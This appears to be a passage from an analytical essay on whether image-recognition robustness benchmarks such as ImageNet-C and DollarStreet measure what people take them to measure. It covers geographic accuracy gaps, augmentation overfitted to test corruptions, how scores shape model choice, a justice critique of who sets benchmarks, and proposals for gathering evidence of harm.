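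| Test set | Net gain in accuracy | Gain per extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 37.7 points | 1.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 63.0 | 1.37 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 73.4 | 1.50 |
| ObjectNet | 51.8 | 1.46 |
| DollarStreet | 18.9 | 0.53 |

The average gain on drawings, renditions and ObjectNet was about 63 points, more than three times the gain on DollarStreet. The gain on GeoDE was 33.5 points. Richards and colleagues also found that, on DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones, and that the accuracy gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. They conclude that progress on standard benchmarks does not reduce such disparities and often makes them worse.

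There is good evidence that large gaps exist, but weaker evidence that they have widened. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates in the two regions, and better models did not have significantly larger or smaller gaps. Differences between GeoDE and DollarStreet may explain this. *DIG In* (2023), which uses both to evaluate image generators, describes DollarStreet as focused on poor and remote places, with no minimum size for the object in the picture. The widening may therefore have more to do with poverty or small objects than with Africa as such.

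The tripling also depends heavily on the weakest models. ResNets, which are older but still capable, already had an average gap of 14.5 points on DollarStreet, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. A gap that tripled to 17 points would have started below 6. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) found that most of the models it tested lost similar amounts of accuracy across incomes and regions.

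A very weak model cannot have a large accuracy gap between regions, because it is wrong nearly everywhere. Suppose one classifier recognises 10% of objects in European homes and 5% in African ones, and a better one recognises 30% and 15%. The gap triples from 5 to 15 points, although European accuracy is still twice African accuracy. The better model is also more accurate for African households, and Richards and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose in every region.

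Labels probably account for some of the gap too. A network trained on ImageNet can output only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers matched DollarStreet's labels to those classes. "Roof" became "tile roof", "toilet" became "toilet seat" and "washing clothes" became "washing machine". A model that outputs "thatched roof" or "bucket" may have recognised the object correctly and still be marked wrong. This construct-irrelevant difficulty is probably greater for poorer homes. CLIP models chose among DollarStreet's original labels instead, so their test differed from that of the other models.

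Another experiment supports this explanation. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one network on DollarStreet photographs, leaving the features it extracts from images unchanged. Its accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the largest gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points, although the retraining used no GeoDE images. Richards and colleagues present these results as evidence for training on more representative data. The results also suggest that most of the original gap came from how the network turned features into labels, rather than from an inability to distinguish the objects. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) found that describing objects by their function reliably narrowed CLIP's gap between rich and poor homes.

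### Newer models

Models from 2025 still work better in richer homes, but the gap has not steadily widened. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on an image model trained without labels, gives a difference of just over 14% between Europe and Africa on DollarStreet, compared with more than 17% for its predecessor. The newer model's accuracy was still 23% lower for low-income homes. These figures are comparable only within one evaluation, since *DINOv2* (2023), the report on that predecessor, had put its shortfall in Africa at 25.7%. *SigLIP 2* (2025), the report on a newer relative of CLIP, gives an accuracy of 55.2% on DollarStreet, up from 52.1% for the previous version of the same size. Its developers saw little or no improvement when they split the results by income.

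The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar disparities in general-purpose AI. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The report adds that benchmarks weighted heavily towards English compound the problem because they give developers less reason to study and improve performance in other languages. Benchmarks could plausibly cause harm this way, but the difference in scores does not show how much of the harm they caused.

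### Whether the benchmarks caused the gap

Richards and colleagues' results are correlations across models. Better models may have larger gaps on DollarStreet because developers chose them by ImageNet scores. But developers also trained them on photographs mostly from Western countries, and might have done so without any benchmark. To separate these explanations, one would need to know which models developers would have built if they had ranked models by their DollarStreet scores from the start.

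A small part of the study comes closer to answering this. Richards and colleagues compared six versions of the same network, ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and five with techniques meant to improve accuracy or robustness. In the table, "Shifted sets" is the average accuracy on standard shifted test sets, and the last two columns give the gap between regions in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet | Shifted sets | GeoDE gap | DollarStreet gap |
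|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 30.3% | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Deep AugMix | 76.7% | **32.9%** | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Texture debiasing | 76.7% | 31.1% | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.4% | 30.1% | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 32.5% | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| CutMix | **78.6%** | 29.4% | 4.4 | 16.1 |

A developer who chose the version with the best score on the shifted sets would take Deep AugMix. Compared with ordinary training, its gap is 1.6 points smaller on DollarStreet and 0.3 points larger on GeoDE. A developer who chose by ImageNet accuracy would take CutMix, whose gap is 0.9 points larger on DollarStreet and 0.6 points smaller on GeoDE. These differences are small and come from one network per technique, but they provide no evidence that choosing by robustness scores widened the gap. Using the benchmarks could still have done harm indirectly, if developers took good scores to mean that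 they did not need to collect photographs from poorer homes.

Whether the harm would count against validity depends on what people concluded from the scores. If a company took high accuracy on ObjectNet to mean that its model would recognise household objects anywhere, the missing homes would be construct underrepresentation, and resulting failures would meet the attribution condition. A company that claimed only robustness to unusual viewpoints would not have made that mistake. The DollarStreet results are direct evidence against the broad interpretation because they show what the scores leave out, even if relying on the scores never harmed anyone.

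### Methods that suit the test

In *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 American researchers, product developers and policy specialists about AI benchmarks. One team leader said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. If that is common, researchers have a strong reason to pursue whatever raises the score.

Robustness benchmarks have had limited reach, however. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers on language and image processing from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated models, 175 used test data from the training distribution and only 53 used shifted data. In medical imaging, 4 of 25 papers used shifted data. Most of these researchers were under pressure to improve their scores on ordinary tests rather than on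 robustness benchmarks.

The clearest case of methods fitted to a robustness benchmark involves augmentation, which means randomly altering training images so that a network learns to tolerate changes. ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its 15 corruptions, so many researchers remove those exact alterations from their training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. In one experiment, they overlaid slightly shifted copies of training images. The result looks much like motion blur, and networks trained on it did much better on blurred images without having seen the test's blur.

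To measure such resemblance, they represent each alteration t by f(t), the average change it causes in a network's internal features. The distance between a method of augmentation and a corruption c is then

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance from a corruption to the closest training alterations, because a network needs only a few similar examples to learn to handle it. When they mixed impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) into the training alterations, error on that noise stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. They also tested 512 combinations of nine basic alterations on small images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained on alterations that resembled a corruption usually handled it better.

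They then designed 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted the severity so that an ordinary network did about equally badly on both sets. The table shows how much each method reduced the error rate compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 65% |
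| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| ANT (noise chosen to be difficult) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian seem equally good, but on the new corruptions AugMix is better by more than four points. The new set is not simply harder, since five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, with changes in error between −3.4 and +1.1 points. Every method in the table still beat ordinary training, so the research had some benefit.

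This case meets the attribution condition better than the geographical gap does. ImageNet-C underrepresents corruption in general, and anyone who chose Patch Gaussian for its score, hoping to handle unfamiliar corruptions, made a worse choice as a result. It is less certain that the benchmark led researchers to develop such methods. AutoAugment, which was designed to improve accuracy on clean images, offers a rough comparison. It kept the largest share of its improvement, but only slightly more than AugMix, which was designed for robustness. A historical study of which ideas researchers tried and abandoned would be better evidence.

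Other results show some benefit outside the benchmark. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested methods on real blurry photographs and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on them. Mintun and colleagues suggest that studies disagree about this because improvements carry over to real damage when it resembles the artificial kind. They recommend setting aside some dissimilar corruptions that nobody uses while developing a method. They compare developing a method on all 15 of ImageNet-C's corruption types to tuning an ordinary classifier on 15 test examples.

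### How people choose models

In Hardy and colleagues' interviews, low scores ruled models out more often than high scores led to their adoption. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. People who built products usually wanted further tests on their own tasks before releasing anything, and one developer had never seen a benchmark determine whether a company launched a model. Those who worked on safety wanted to know how well a model would perform in absolute terms, which rankings could not show.

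Less technical users may give a high score more weight. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including policymakers, managers and data scientists, about choosing language models. Many could not relate a raw score to their own work, but they expected that seeing raw scores would push them towards the highest-scoring model, even if another was equally good in practice and better suited to the city's values.

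Both studies deal with AI benchmarks in general, and they record what people said about their choices, not what they did. Still, they point to different harms. If high scores lead buyers to adopt bad models, the failures will eventually become visible. But when buyers reject a good model because of a low score, nobody finds out how it would have performed, so studies of deployed models will tend to miss this harm.

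Published results matter more because few buyers run their own tests. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, note that people usually rely on the results in a developer's documentation when deciding whether to adopt a model. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools at an American hospital, none of which met the expectations created by its measured accuracy. The study does not show that the hospital would have chosen better tools without those measurements.

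Benchmarks also help people find failures before release. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees described a falling score that led a team to discover a mistake, undo a change or prepare another version of the model at the last minute. This works even with a fairly crude test, because the team compares two versions of a model on the same data, and many faults in the test affect both equally. The developers of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 tested their models on DollarStreet and published the results, so anyone planning to sort photographs from poor households could learn of the problem before the models failed on those pictures.

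### Who decides what to measure

Some critics object more to the power of those who decide what counts as progress than to particular scores. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that well-funded institutions create most of the influential benchmarks and collect most of the rewards, while others have to compete on terms those institutions set. Four of the "faces of oppression" identified by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young are central to their argument: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism, which means treating a dominant group's outlook as the universal norm.

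Their argument combines claims about validity with claims about justice. One way to separate them is to ask which complaints would remain if every score meant what people think it means.

| Complaint | If every score were valid |
|---|---|
| Designers have not defined or tested what their benchmarks measure | It would disappear |
| Tests centre on Western people and places, but people treat the results as universal | It would disappear, although the tests might still neglect other regions |
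| Researchers without large computing budgets cannot compete | It would remain |
| Companies profit from researchers' unpaid efforts to improve the scores that companies helped to make important | It would remain |
| The public has no say over which scores guide decisions | It would remain |

The complaints that would disappear are about validity, and the attribution condition applies to any harm caused by the flaws they describe. Branford and Kraft describe how such a harm could arise. Data from poorly represented regions cost money to collect but do not raise scores on tests that omit those regions, so developers leave the data out and their models work badly there. This is a reasonable causal hypothesis, but the paper does not test it. Evidence for it would include developers rejecting such data after seeing that scores stay the same, or starting to buy the data when a benchmark adds the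 region.

The remaining complaints are about justice. Even a perfectly accurate leaderboard could exclude a university that can't afford to train large models. By the attribution condition, that is a policy problem that better test images would not solve. Branford and Kraft would probably regard this separation of policy problems from measurement problems as too neat, because the people who set the standards also decide which faults are worth correcting. They are right that the two problems can reinforce each other, but the separation is still useful because the remedies differ. More varied photographs can correct a regional bias, while sharing authority requires changing how funding works and who makes decisions.

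Branford and Kraft call the result an avoidable structural injustice, meaning one that arises largely from ordinary, well-meant behaviour but that powerful organisations could change. Their examples come mainly from language models. They mention that a former chief scientist of Meta admitted colleagues had used different versions of a model for different tests, and that OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark, initially without disclosing it, and then advertised its results on that benchmark. These cases show that companies have had opportunities to influence evaluations and have sometimes taken them, but they provide little evidence about ImageNet-C or WILDS.

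Some may object that anyone can publish a benchmark, but Branford and Kraft reply that publishing one does not make others use it. DollarStreet partly supports both sides. It measures something that the standard tests had neglected, and the developers of major models now report results on it. But its history also fits the view that a new measure needs powerful supporters. Researchers have used it to study geographic bias since 2019, as *DIG In* notes, and an early study of this kind, by DeVries and colleagues, came from Facebook (now Meta).

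Branford and Kraft also overstate the law when they write that the EU AI Act requires benchmarking for high-risk systems, since Article 15 does not prescribe a benchmark. They want regulators to support repeated local evaluations in which the people affected can dispute both the results and the criteria. These evaluations could improve validity by revealing conditions that a test omits, such as unpaved roads in a test for self-driving cars. They are also meant to give the people affected a say, which a validity study cannot do.

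### Evidence that benchmark makers could collect

The easiest step is to state what a benchmark should and should not be used for. Hardy and colleagues recommend that designers document how people should and should not interpret the results. A statement such as "for comparing training methods, not for approving a product" lets an evaluator check papers and advertisements for misuse. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluating a learning method from evaluating an application. Choosing a model for an application requires knowing more than its accuracy, including which mistakes are dangerous and how people will respond to the system's output.

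Reporting results for each affected group would reveal gaps like the one on DollarStreet. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that each test run already produces an answer and a score for every item, and that evaluators usually discard these after calculating the total. If evaluators published them with each item's region or income, others could compare the groups, so designers would not need to calculate every comparison themselves. Designers could keep the images private to limit contamination, but this would make the labels harder to check.

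Such results require photographs from more homes, not just more photographs of the same homes. The version of DollarStreet used for DINOv2 has 16,073 images from 289 homes, about 56 per home and five homes per country. Suppose a model is right on 70% of 1,000 images from one region and 60% of 1,000 from another. If the images were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would be 10 ± 4 points. With 56 images per home and a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same home, each set is about as informative as 155 independent images, and the interval is 10 ± 11 points.

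Following models after deployment would provide the most direct evidence of harm, but it requires many deployments. Suppose 10% of high-scoring models fail in their first year, compared with 20% of low-scoring models. A study would need about 200 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If buyers use only high-scoring models, the study will have no low-scoring group for comparison. Hospitals could partly make up for this by running some rejected models in the background, without showing doctors the output, and checking the models' answers later.

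To find out whether a benchmark improves choices, researchers have to compare it with another way of choosing:

effect of the benchmark = average local accuracy of models chosen with it − average local accuracy of models chosen without it

Researchers could give 100 hospitals the same list of classifiers, with each model's ordinary accuracy and price, and show the benchmark scores to a randomly selected half. Each hospital would choose a model, and the researchers would test it on that hospital's own slides. If accuracy varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 6 points, the study could estimate the benchmark's effect to within about 2.4 points. The effect may well be close to zero when out-of-distribution accuracy closely follows ordinary accuracy, since both would then lead to the same choice.

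A version that needs no new deployments uses existing test results from many hospitals. Researchers choose some models by benchmark score, some by ordinary accuracy and some at random, then compare how well they did at hospitals that supplied none of the benchmark's data. This leaves out how people react to scores. Amsterdam's staff, for example, described a pull towards the top-ranked model. The method also works only for models already tested at enough hospitals.

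### Who could bear the cost

University groups that create benchmarks can reasonably pay to state the intended uses and publish detailed results. They usually cannot pay to follow hundreds of products, and they have no access to hospital records. Companies that advertise a score as proof of reliability have more money and gain from the claim, so they should pay for at least part of the follow-up. An independent body should analyse the data, because a seller has an interest in finding no failures.

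Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by independent evaluators. Developers reported little about social effects such as bias, and independent evaluators covered unequal performance between groups more thoroughly. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators required them. Large buyers, such as national health services, could therefore make follow-up data a condition of purchase and share the results with smaller hospitals. Regulators could require the same data for high-risk products. Public research funders could pay for comparisons with other ways of choosing products, since no single seller has much reason to finance them.
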